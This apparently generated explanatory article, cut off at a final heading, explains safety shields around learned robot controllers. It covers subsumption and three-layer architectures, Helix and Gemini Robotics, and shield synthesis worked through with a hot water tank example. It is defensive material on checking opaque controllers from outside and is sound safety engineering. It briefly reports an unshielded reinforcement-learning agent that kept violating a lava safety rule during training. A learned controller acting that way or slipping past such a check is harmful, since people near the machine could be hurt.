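# Safety shields around learned controllers: what they take from layered robot control and when their guarantee holds

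## Learned controllers and the idea of checking them from outside

A safety shield sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It checks every command against a formal rule and a model of the surroundings, and it blocks or replaces any command that could lead to a violation. Engineers most want a shield when the controller is a trained system, usually a neural network, because nobody can tell from inspecting the network what it will do in every situation. The idea resembles an older one in robotics, where designers since the 1980s have stacked fast, simple layers of control beneath slower planners. Shields and layers both build on the control loop.

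### The control loop

In cruise control, for example, the driver sets a speed of 100 kilometres an hour. A sensor measures the actual speed, a small computer turns the difference into a throttle command, the engine speeds the car up or lets it slow down, and the sensor measures again. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online summary of a textbook chapter on feedback, calls this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation the central concept in control engineering. The loop copes with unexpected hills and headwinds because they show up as errors in the speed, which the next command corrects. One drawback is that sensor noise also affects the car's motion.

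The controller is the rule in the middle of the loop that maps observations to commands. In a simple cruise control, this rule can be a sum of three terms, which depend on the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An engineer chooses a constant for each term and can calculate on paper how the car will respond.

### Controllers that come out of training

A learned controller, also called a policy, does the same job, but a training procedure rather than an engineer sets its constants, which are called parameters. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic.

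Most learned controllers are trained by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, people steer a robot through a task by remote control, and training adjusts the network's parameters until its commands resemble theirs. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists about 10,000 hours of recorded robot operation for a model called π0 and 970,000 recorded episodes for another, OpenVLA. Reinforcement learning does not need examples to copy. The controller acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and training shifts the parameters towards commands that bring more reward in the long run. The designer specifies what counts as success and leaves training to find a way to achieve it.

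Many robots are now trained in both ways. RECAP, a method that Kadam and Parsa describe, learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions together. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, and on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Both training procedures make bad commands rarer, but neither includes a step that rules a command out.

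The largest learned controllers for robots are vision-language-action models. Such a model takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and often the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs motor commands, usually in short batches. Its developers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, by Kadam and Parsa's count. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes from its definition systems that only choose from a list of ready-made skills. The distinction matters for safety because an engineer can inspect every skill on a short list, but a model that generates motor commands directly can produce movements that nobody has inspected.

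### Why nobody can vouch for the inside

A controller is opaque when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot check or reliably interpret what happens in between. It can be opaque even when its parameters are public. Anyone can download OpenVLA and read its 7 billion parameters, but none of them corresponds to a rule such as "stop if someone reaches in". *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) attributes this difficulty to the size and complexity of such networks, and adds that few researchers had tried to interpret networks that control robots.

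Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, have since studied π0.5, a successor of π0. They took activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output) from one task and injected them while the model was observing the scene of another. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the model reproduced the movements of the original task. On a physical arm, the same intervention redirected the robot in 26 of 26 runs in one orientation and in 18 of 26 in another. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the model ties particular scenes to particular movements, which would explain why small changes in a scene disrupt it. These results reveal a strong tendency inside the controller, but they fall far short of proving that it will never issue a particular command. The field is also young. In October 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand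 Instructions?* reported finding no earlier systematic study of how these models internally process changes in the wording of an instruction.

The obvious alternative is to test the controller from outside, but it has long been known that there can be too many possible inputs to try them all. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a machine at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers, which makes 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 multiplications a second, trying them all would take about 30,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal faults but can never show that none are left. A controller that works from a camera has far more possible inputs than the multiplier, since even a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has 2^100 possible values.

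A less demanding goal than certainty is to bound the rate of failure. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, does this for self-driving cars. If every mile carries a chance *p* of a fatal crash, then *n* miles pass without one with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p*, this probability has to fall to 5%, which happens at roughly *n* = 3/*p*. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so matching that rate as the bound requires 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a press account of the report, gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need over twelve years, though a larger fleet could do it faster. The test bounds the failure rate only for the version of the software that did the driving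 and for roads like the ones it drove on.

Learned controllers can fail when conditions differ even slightly from those in training. OpenVLA and π0 both succeed on more than 90% of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used simulated test for robot arms. Kadam and Parsa report that both fell to 0% when other researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. An arm that misses a bowl has not necessarily endangered anyone, and Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, warn against treating robustness scores as evidence of safety unless the test involves an actual hazard. Task success does not show that a controller is safe either. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a slippery grid beside simulated lava. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule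 throughout training.

### What "never" means

Proving that a machine never does something requires an exact definition of "never". The *state* of a system describes everything that matters about it at one moment, such as "100 km/h, with 40 metres to the car ahead". A *trace* records states and commands in order, such as "40 metres, hold speed; 35 metres, brake; 38 metres, hold speed". A *specification* formally defines which traces are acceptable, such as "the speed is at most 110 km/h in every state".

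Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard way of sorting such statements. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set. (Adding the commands to the sequence, as a trace does, changes nothing in the reasoning.)

A *safety property* has the form "this bad thing never happens", as in "the car never exceeds 110 km/h". Every violation occurs at some finite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. A *liveness property* has the form "this good thing eventually happens", as in "the car eventually reaches the speed the driver set". Any finite stretch of behaviour can be continued in a way that satisfies the property, so a violation can't be established from a finite record. A car that has crawled along for an hour may still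 speed up. With a deadline, as in "the car reaches the set speed within thirty seconds", this becomes a safety property, because a violation is certain once thirty seconds have passed without the car reaching that speed.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the car stays below 110 km/h until it has parked" splits into "it never reaches 110 before parking" and "it eventually parks". Anything that watches a machine as it runs sees only the trace so far, so it can step in just before a safety property breaks but can never catch a liveness property breaking. One weakness of safety properties is that a machine can often satisfy them by doing nothing, as when a car stays under the speed limit because its engine is off.

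### A model with two states

Stepping in before a violation requires some model of what each command can lead to. The usual one is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of commands and, for every state and command, the probabilities of the possible next states. These transition probabilities depend only on the present state and the command, not on how the system got there. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for each step.

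Suppose a car's cruise control has a radar, and the only two states that matter are whether the car ahead is far or near. The numbers in this example are invented.

| State | Command | Next state "far" | Next state "near" |
|---|---|---|---|
| far | hold speed | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| far | brake | 1 | 0 |
| near | hold speed | 0 | 1 |
| near | brake | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If a controller always holds its speed, the probability that the car goes twenty steps without coming near is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Under the specification "the car is never near", holding speed in the state "far" has a one in ten chance of causing a violation at the next step. The only acceptable command is therefore to brake every time, so the car makes no progress. A designer who finds this too restrictive can tolerate a small risk instead. The lava experiments in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* used risk thresholds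 of 0.01 and 0.001, and another experiment, in which an opponent chased the agent, used a threshold of zero. With a threshold of zero, the shield depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

### Two ways to gain assurance

Dijkstra's alternative to 30,000 years of testing was to reason from how the multiplier works inside. Someone who knows this can show that if certain cases come out right, all the others must as well. For learned controllers, this approach is called neural network verification, and a yearly competition tests what current programs can verify. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The programs must prove that every permitted input leads to a permitted output, or produce a counterexample.

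*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a round in which the aircraft collision avoidance problems used networks with five inputs and 13,000 parameters. The image-reading transformers, which are related to the networks inside vision-language-action models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters because the proposers had cut them down to make them tractable. The property to prove about them was also modest, namely that a small picture keeps its label when no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. A current vision-language-action model is some twenty to fifty times larger. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

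Better tools may close some of that gap, but people must still specify what the tools should prove. Nobody knows how to write "a child is standing in front of the robot" as a condition on pixels. One benchmark in the competition avoids this problem by adding a second network. The first network steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera pictures, and the second generates those pictures from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that represent variation in the surroundings. Conditions on these four numbers are easy to write, but the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, and the real camera may produce others.

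The alternative is to restrict what the controller can cause without examining its internals. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as something that assigns a set of allowed commands to every state. If the controller's command is in the set, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the shield replaces it with a command from the set. This definition doesn't involve the controller's parameters, so any proof about the allowed commands would still hold if an engineer replaced the three-constant cruise control with a network of 7 billion parameters. People check the shield instead, and they can design it so that Dijkstra's kind of reasoning works on it.

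Kim and colleagues rate formal guarantees as stronger than statistical evidence or plain observation, but a formal guarantee holds only within its explicit model and constraints. For a shield, these conditions amount to five premises about its authority over the machine, its fallback, its model of the environment, its knowledge of the state and its specification.

The central claim of shielding is that a checked component outside a learned controller can guarantee that the machine never violates its safety specification, whatever happens inside the controller.

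## Layers in robot control and which layer overrides which

A shield can guarantee safety only if its command overrides the learned controller's when the two conflict. Roboticists had to decide which component overrides which decades before neural networks controlled robots. Their layered designs resemble a shield with a controller stacked on top, but in the best-known design, the top layer overrides the layers below it.

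### Sense, plan, act

Until about 1985, most researchers divided a robot's control system into three parts. A sensing system turned camera or sonar readings into a model of the world, a planner used that model to search for a way to reach the goal, and an execution system carried out the plan. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a history and defence of later designs, Gat calls this approach sense-plan-act. Information flowed only from sensors to motors. Nearly all the research went into modelling and planning, because executing a plan seemed as easy as running a computer program.

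The approach suited static surroundings. *Intelligence without reason* points out that Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s, and its successors at Stanford and Toulouse all worked in mostly static environments and relied on large offboard computers. In changing surroundings, the plan can be out of date before it is ready. If a robot plans for ten seconds while a person walks towards it at one metre a second, the plan places that person ten metres too far away. Execution can also go wrong, because when one step has an unexpected outcome, the robot still carries out the remaining steps even though they no longer fit the situation. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", because someone has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

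Gat traces both failures to stored information that no longer matches reality. Some researchers therefore wanted robots to store as little as possible and keep checking their sensors instead. But a sonar pulse that strikes a smooth wall at an angle bounces away and produces no echo, so a robot without memory has no record of the wall it detected a moment ago.

### Subsumption

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides the control system by task instead of by function. Each layer connects sensors to motors and adds a level of competence, an informal description of what the robot should be able to do in any surroundings it meets. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places. Level 3 adds maps and routes, and levels 4 to 7 add noticing changes, reasoning about particular objects,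 planning changes to the world and predicting how objects behave. Brooks had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

The builder debugs level 0 thoroughly and never alters it again. Level 1, a separate layer, reads data from level 0 and sometimes injects its own data into it. Brooks named the design the subsumption architecture because each new layer can take over the role of the layers below.

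A layer consists of small modules, each of them a finite state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a few named states, and fixed rules move it to another when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The modules share no memory and communicate only by messages along "wires". A layer can interfere with a lower one by attaching an extra wire in one of two places:

- At a module's output, a message on the extra wire blocks whatever the module sends for a set time. Brooks called this inhibition.
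- At a module's input, a message on the extra wire blocks the usual messages and takes their place. Brooks called this suppression.

At level 0, one module treats every obstacle that the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away, and adds up the forces. If the total force is large enough, the Runaway module commands a turn in its direction. Another module, Collide, sends a halt message whenever something is straight ahead. Level 1 adds a module that picks a new heading every ten seconds or so, and another, Avoid, that combines this heading with the total force. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's. The robot now wanders but still steers around obstacles, because Avoid's command includes the force from them.

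The robot spent a few hours moving around a laboratory and a machine room without a collision. Brooks noted that the moving obstacles had been kept slow, and that a fast enough one might have hit the robot.

The lower layers keep running underneath the higher ones. If a higher layer produces no result in time, nothing suppresses the layer below, and the robot falls back on simpler behaviour. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) gives the timing for a later version. A suppressing message lasts two clock ticks, and a tick was about 0.04 seconds on most of the robots, so a higher layer that stops sending messages loses control within roughly 0.08 seconds. This protects the robot when a higher layer stops working, but not when it keeps sending bad commands, which is the main worry with a learned controller.

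### The direction of override

When two layers of a subsumption robot disagree, the higher layer's message normally reaches the motors. If an engineer put a learned controller on top of level 0 and wired it in the way Brooks wired Avoid, its turn commands would replace Runaway's even when they led into an obstacle. A shield needs the reverse arrangement, which can be built with the same kind of wire. The checked component below lets the learned controller's command through unless it is unsafe, in which case it replaces the command with its own.

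In Brooks's own robots, one reflex overrode higher layers, as a shield overrides a learned controller. On Allen, the robot of the 1986 paper, the second layer suppressed the first layer's obstacle avoidance, but the reflex that halted the robot in front of an object "operated autonomously and unchanged". Tom and Jerry, a pair of toy cars, chased moving objects while a similar reflex kept them from hitting their targets. The reflex took priority only because Brooks had attached no suppressing wire to it, and the architecture allowed anyone adding a layer later to attach one. No one proved that the reflex was sufficient. Brooks conceded that there was no advance guarantee that simple behaviours would combine as intended, and that the designer was relying on "expectations without hard proofs".

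Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone published their experiments with subsumption in 1991, and Gat quotes their criticism at length. They found that low levels should sometimes override high ones, and that ranking one behaviour above another could be completely artificial. Their most important complaint was that higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers could not design the layers separately. A small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller.

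Independence matters for safety proofs as well as for convenience. A proof about level 0 assumes that level 0 has its usual messages, so it no longer applies to the running machine if a higher layer can replace them. A later programming language from Brooks's group reduced this problem by grouping modules into units whose internals other units could not access. One unit could still suppress another's messages, which left open the question of which unit should override which.

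### Three layers sorted by memory

Subsumption robots moved quickly but struggled with longer tasks. Herbert, the most ambitious, collected empty soda cans from offices, but Gat knew of no record of it completing a whole retrieval flawlessly. Tooth, a small robot finished in 1989, picked up styrofoam cups and carried them to a light bulb. It ran dozens of trials without failing, though Gat acknowledges that Herbert's task was much harder. Tooth's higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results. However, changing Tooth's task meant rewriting its program.

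At least three groups solved this problem at about the same time, more or less independently, by putting a planner back on top of the reactive layer and adding a component between the two. Gat's version was called ATLANTIS. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues describe another version, 3T, in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*. Gat calls the three layers the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator, and assigns an algorithm to a layer based on what the algorithm stores.

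| Layer | What it stores | What it does | Cycle time in 3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Little or nothing | Turns sensor readings into motor commands | Milliseconds |
| Sequencer | Memory of the past | Chooses the next behaviour, without search | Tenths of a second |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Plans and carries out other slow searches | Seconds to tens of seconds |

In ATLANTIS the sequencer calls the deliberator when it needs a result, while in 3T the planner gives the sequencer plans to carry out.

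Gat requires each round of the controller's computation to finish within a fixed time, short enough to keep the robot's motion stable. This excludes most planning, because the time a search takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Except in filters that smooth sensor readings, anything the controller stores should also expire after a fixed time, which limits how long a wrong value can cause problems.

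The controller must also "fail cognizantly", meaning that it must detect its own failures. Gat considers algorithms that never fail impossible on real robots, and instead wants algorithms that always detect a failure, so that the higher layers can recover. The robot Alfred, for example, followed walls using a sonar on its side, and stopped if it travelled more than two metres without a valid reading. This condition has limits, since a robot can do harm in the two metres before it detects the problem.

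A shield must finish its check before the motor moves, because a later check can't prevent the movement. The 3T architecture could not guarantee such deadlines. A designer could request that a skill, a piece of code in the lowest layer, run at a certain frequency, but the system could not interrupt a skill that took too long. Bonasso and colleagues say that none of their tasks needed this guarantee. They also mention CIRCA, an architecture with a strong claim to meeting hard deadlines, which at the time had run only in simulation.

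### Alfred's safety rule

Alfred was a cylinder twelve inches across with a ring of twelve sonars. At a robot contest in 1993, it came second in escaping from a furnished office and was the only robot to complete a coffee delivery in a maze. At the core of its controller, a safety rule was always running, whichever behaviour the sequencer had selected. The rule divided the area in front of the robot into a near "hard" zone and a "soft" zone further out. On every pass, Alfred followed the first line that applied:

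1. After a collision while moving forward, back up slowly for a few seconds.
2. After a collision while moving backward, stop for a few seconds.
3. With an obstacle in the hard zone, stop.
4. With an obstacle in the soft zone, slow down.
5. Otherwise, gradually speed up to a maximum.

Suppose Alfred is driving at full speed towards a chair. When the chair enters the soft zone, line 4 slows Alfred immediately. If the chair then enters the hard zone, line 3 stops it. If a steering behaviour turns Alfred past the chair first, line 5 gradually raises the speed again. One echo is enough to slow Alfred down, but it takes a series of clear readings to bring it back to full speed. This helps with smooth walls, because even if three out of four pulses bounce away, the fourth slows Alfred and the three clear readings that follow speed it up only slightly.

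The first line backs the robot up because stopping would have kept its drive mechanism under stress. Alfred detected collisions from the current in its motors, and by then the mechanism was already under stress. If the robot had merely stopped, its motors would have held it in that position. Backing up was also risky because the obstacle zones did not use the rear-facing sonars. Alfred could discover an obstacle behind it only by hitting it, in which case line 2 applied.

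The rule could correct mistakes made by other behaviours. A simple wall-following program turns towards the wall when the echo disappears, and Gat writes that the robot would then eventually collide "unless the safety module stops it". A shield needs to override the learned controller in the same way. But Alfred had no proof that the rule was sufficient. Such a proof would have to show that the robot can always stop within the depth of the hard zone and that the sonars detect everything that enters it, which is already false for the smooth walls.

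### Speed, memory and authority

Two layers can differ in speed, memory or authority. The faster layer finishes its computation sooner, relative to how quickly the surroundings change. Layers that differ in memory store different information. When two layers issue conflicting commands, the command from the layer with more authority reaches the motors.

Layers that react quickly usually store little, because maintaining a model of the world and planning with it takes time. Gat observed this in the algorithms that roboticists had found useful, and adds that a controller could contain a planner if the planner were fast enough or the environment slow enough. Neither speed nor memory determines which layer can override another. Allen's obstacle avoidance and Alfred's safety rule both ran in the bottom layer, reacted quickly and stored almost nothing. A higher layer could override Allen's avoidance,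 whereas Alfred's rule could stop the robot whatever behaviour was active. A diagram that labels the bottom layer "reactive" therefore doesn't show which layer has the final say, the information that matters most for safety.

A shield most of all needs the authority to override the learned controller, and it must be fast enough to do so in time. The same is true of Simplex, an architecture in which a simple, checked controller takes over from a complex one when necessary.

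### Planning before the robot starts

A shield doesn't fit into any of Gat's layers. It runs at the controller's pace, right next to the motors, but it stores information about the future, specifically which commands could lead to a violation later. Finding those commands takes a search, which Gat assigns to the deliberator. The shield's designer avoids the delay by running the search in advance. A program searches the environment model for the winning region (the states from which some choice of commands keeps the system safe whatever the modelled environment does) and stores the allowed commands for each state. At run time the shield only looks up the current state. For the two-state car that must never be "near", the shield stores a single rule, which is to brake in the state "far".

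A shield's stored table covers every course of events that the model allows, whereas a plan assumes one course and becomes useless when something else happens. So when a person steps in front of the robot, the shield reads a different entry. The table fails only if the model omits something that happens or if the shield looks up the wrong state.

Roboticists had already considered universal plans, which store the right action for every possible state. Gat objects that a robot often cannot tell which state it is in, and that a universal plan's actions don't depend on what the robot has done so far. Bonasso and colleagues add that the real world is too complex for anyone to plan for every situation.

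The objection about history is the easiest for a shield to meet, because the designer can make the relevant history part of the state, for instance by adding a counter to enforce a thirty-second deadline. This enlarges the table, since every added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, and forty such facts produce about a trillion. A shield can still be smaller than a universal plan, because it needs only the facts that bear on the danger. Alfred had to track its place in the maze to deliver coffee, but its safety rule needed only the obstacle zones, recent collisions and its own motion. The objection about not knowing the current state applies to shields in full, since even with a correct table, a shield gives a wrong answer if it looks up the wrong entry.

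### Robots with two learned layers

Some current robots have layers that are neural networks. Figure's announcement of *Helix*, a model for humanoid robots, describes a slow network called System 2 and a fast one called System 1. System 2 has 7 billion parameters and interprets camera images and instructions seven to nine times a second. It passes its result to System 1 as a list of numbers. System 1 has 80 million parameters and combines the latest list with fresh sensor data to command the robot's upper body 200 times a second. It issues about 22 to 29 commands for every update from System 2, without waiting for the slower network to finish.

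Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* extends the design to the whole body and adds another learned layer, System 0, which runs 1,000 times a second. System 0 has 10 million parameters and turns System 1's targets into joint commands while keeping the robot balanced. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Helix 2.5 followed in September 2026. According to the Chinese news report *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (IT之家, 2026), it succeeded at 56% of its tasks in 30 homes it had never seen, compared with 8% without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour. These success rates do not measure safety.

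Other companies use similar divisions. NVIDIA describes its GR00T N1 as a dual-system architecture inspired by human cognition, with a vision-language model as one component. NVIDIA has since released GR00T N1.7 in early access and previewed GR00T N2, whose new architecture it calls a world action model. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, one learned model plans and another moves the robot (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planning model can work out the next step while the robot is still acting.

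Layering of this kind addresses the delays of sense-plan-act, but it does not establish a safety property. In Helix, System 1 carries out System 2's instructions, and no formal rule specifies when it should not. Figure also trained the two networks together, adjusting System 2 according to the errors in System 1's commands. Training determines the meaning of the list of numbers passed between them, so an engineer has no obvious way to write a safety rule about it. Hartley and Pipitone's complaint about layers that depend on one another's internal workings also applies here.

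Figure states that System 0 ensures every motion is executed "smoothly, safely, and stably", and supports this with its training method and demonstrations but no proof. System 0 would be easier to verify than the networks above it. It is smaller than the largest network in the 2026 verification competition, and its inputs are the positions and motion of the robot's body instead of camera images. An engineer could plausibly write a condition such as "no joint is ever commanded past its limit". But because System 0 receives no images, even a complete proof about it could not show that the robot stops for a child.

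In Gemini Robotics 2, the slow layer's planning model can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Hansen and Xu report that in tests it halted a humanoid and resumed work only when the area was clear. But this safeguard depends on a learned model recognising the person in time. On a separate test of locating key moments in video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model's average error was 0.96 seconds. If it were similarly late in reacting to a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second, they would come about 1.4 metres closer. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the stopping feature in its models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

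Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends a reasoning model to judge whether an instruction is safe, low-level controllers to prevent collisions and manage balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. It does not require the low-level controllers to be hand-written or proved correct, so a learned network such as System 0 could manage balance without any guarantee.

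## How a shield is computed and what its guarantee assumes

A shield can give a guarantee because a program derives the shield's allowed commands from a specification and an environment model, and the derivation comes with a proof. A low-level controller gives no such guarantee just because it usually prevents collisions.

### From circuits to learned controllers

The method began in hardware design. Some circuits are too complex to verify in full, and a company that buys part of a chip from a supplier may not have its source code. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small extra circuit, which they called a shield, that reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break one of a few critical properties. Shield synthesis constructs this circuit automatically from the properties.

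Their example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The full controller may use car sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate timing algorithms, but the shield needs only three rules. The two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. A shield for the first two rules needs no memory and consists of three logic gates. The last rule depends on what the lights showed before, so a shield for all three needs 5 one-bit memory cells and 41 gates. Bloem and colleagues planted a bug that made an existing controller, at one rare moment, pass green straight from the farm road to the highway. The shield replaced that output with red for both roads, and from the next step it copied the controller's output again.

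A shield of this kind must meet two requirements. *Correctness* means that the design and the shield together satisfy the properties, even if the design alone does not. *Minimum interference* means that the shield changes an output only when necessary, and as little as possible. Without the second requirement, a shield could show red to both roads forever, which satisfies all three traffic rules. The shield must also act within the same step, because a crossing needs lights at every moment. Some earlier enforcement methods are unsuitable for this because they halted a program when it was about to break a rule, or held back its actions until they had proved safe.

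The program that computes the shield does not use the design, so the same shield works with any design that has the same inputs and outputs, and only the shield needs to be certified. The computation can still be slow. For a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection, computing the shield took 0.1 seconds for the simplest property and more than an hour for three of the larger combinations of properties.

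The traffic rules concern only the lights and the emergency signal, so that shield needs no model of the physical world. For a robot or a water tank, whether a command is safe depends on what happens after it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) therefore added an environment model and applied the method to learned controllers. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review by some of the same researchers, relates shields to supervisory control theory, in which a high-level controller disables certain commands of the controllers below it. That theory places the shield above the other controllers instead of next to the motors, but gives it the same authority.

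### The construction

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method with the example of a 100-litre hot water tank. Users draw between 0 and 1 litre a second. The inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second when open and nothing when closed. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows beforehand. The learned controller must learn when to open and close the valve to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

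A program computes the shield in five steps.

1. **Specification automaton.** The engineer writes the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second. The limits on the level are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)): if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it is also closed at the two steps after that. The rule for opening is its mirror image. A program translates the formulas into a finite state machine that reads a trace step by step and enters an error state as soon as the trace breaks a rule.
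2. **Environment model.** Another finite state machine describes how the level can change. With the valve open, the level rises by between 0 litres (1 in, 1 out) and 2 litres (2 in, 0 out) each second. With the valve closed, it falls by between 0 and 1 litre. The model contains no probabilities and no heater. It may include events that never happen in the real tank, but it must not leave out any that can.
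3. **Game.** The program combines the two machines into one, whose states are pairs of a specification state and a model state. It treats the result as a game in which the system picks a valve command and the environment picks how the level changes. The system wins if the specification's error state never comes up. The environment isn't a real opponent; treating it as one forces the program to consider the worst outcome of every command.
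4. **Winning region.** The program starts with *W*₀, the set of all states that break no rule. It then computes *W*ₙ₊₁, which contains the states in *W*ₙ that have at least one command whose every modelled outcome is also in *W*ₙ. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set *W* is the winning region. With finitely many states this has to happen eventually, and Könighofer and colleagues note that the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the game.
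5. **Allowed commands.** For every state in *W*, the shield allows exactly those commands whose every modelled outcome is in *W*.

### The tank in numbers

A state of the tank consists of the level in whole litres, the valve setting, and the number of seconds the valve must still keep that setting. The program starts from every state whose level is between 1 and 99.

The first round removes the states in which the valve has to stay open and the level is 98 or 99, because another 2 litres would bring the level to 100 or more. It also removes those in which the valve has to stay closed and the level is 1, because the tank could run dry within a second. The second round removes the states in which the valve has to stay open for two more seconds and the level is 96 or 97. A second later the level could be 98 or 99 with one second still to go, and the first round has already removed those states.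 For the same reason, the second round removes the state in which the valve has to stay closed for two more seconds and the level is 2. The third round removes nothing, so the computation ends with nine states removed.

| Valve | Seconds before it may switch | Levels in the winning region |
|---|---|---|
| open | 2 | 1 to 95 |
| open | 1 | 1 to 97 |
| open | 0 | 1 to 99 |
| closed | 2 | 3 to 99 |
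| closed | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| closed | 0 | 1 to 99 |

The shield's limits follow from this table. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which the level can rise by 3 × 2 = 6 litres. It can reach 99 litres from 93, but 100 from 94, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the level can fall by 3 litres. It can drop to 1 litre from 4, but to 0 from 3, so the shield forbids closing the valve below 4 litres.

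Two more limits apply when the valve is free to switch. An open valve may stay open for another second only if the tank holds at most 97 litres, and a closed valve may stay closed only if it holds at least 2. Suppose the controller opens the valve at 93 litres while nobody draws water and the inflow is at its maximum. The level rises to 95, 97 and then 99, and the shield closes the valve even if the controller's choice is to keep it open. The level then stays at 99 until someone draws water, and the shield blocks every attempt to open the valve until the level falls to 93.

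Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment. Two seconds later the level is at most 98, still within the limits, but the valve has to stay open for another second and the tank may overflow. The last chance to prevent this was at 94 litres. Bloem and colleagues' shield likewise intervenes when the design is about to leave the winning region, "before the damage is detected".

Alshiekh and colleagues' version of the game has 602 states, most of them in the winning region, and their program computed the shield in under a second. A shield that forbids opening the valve above 93 litres is slightly stricter than the written rule. At 93.5 litres, the worst outcome of opening the valve is 99.5 litres, which satisfies the rule, but the shield blocks it. A finer model would make the shield slightly less strict.

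### Offering a list or correcting a choice

The same winning region yields two kinds of shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the controller a list of the allowed commands before it decides. A *post-posed* shield checks the command the controller has chosen and replaces it if it isn't allowed. At 95 litres, with the valve closed and free to switch, a preemptive shield offers only "keep closed". If the controller chooses "open" under a post-posed shield, the shield sends "keep closed" to the valve instead.

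Either kind of shield can be turned into the other, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes. The list contains every choice that the correcting shield would leave alone, and a correcting shield needs only the list and a safe replacement for any choice not on it. In practice, a list works only with a controller that can take one as input. Könighofer and colleagues mention versions of common learning algorithms that accept a set of forbidden commands as an extra input. A correcting shield also works with a controller that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

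This difference affects safety when the controller is opaque. A list protects the machine only if something outside the network prevents it from choosing a command that isn't on the list. If the network just receives the list as another input, it may still choose a command that isn't on it, and nobody can check in advance whether it will. A correcting shield doesn't depend on the controller choosing safe commands.

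A correcting shield must choose a replacement when several commands are safe. In Alshiekh and colleagues' basic version, the choice is arbitrary but fixed. They also let the controller rank commands, in which case the shield takes the first safe one. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, pick the safe command numerically closest to the original and describe how best to choose as an open problem. The guarantee is the same in every case, because any allowed command keeps the machine in the winning region.

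### Why no violation can occur

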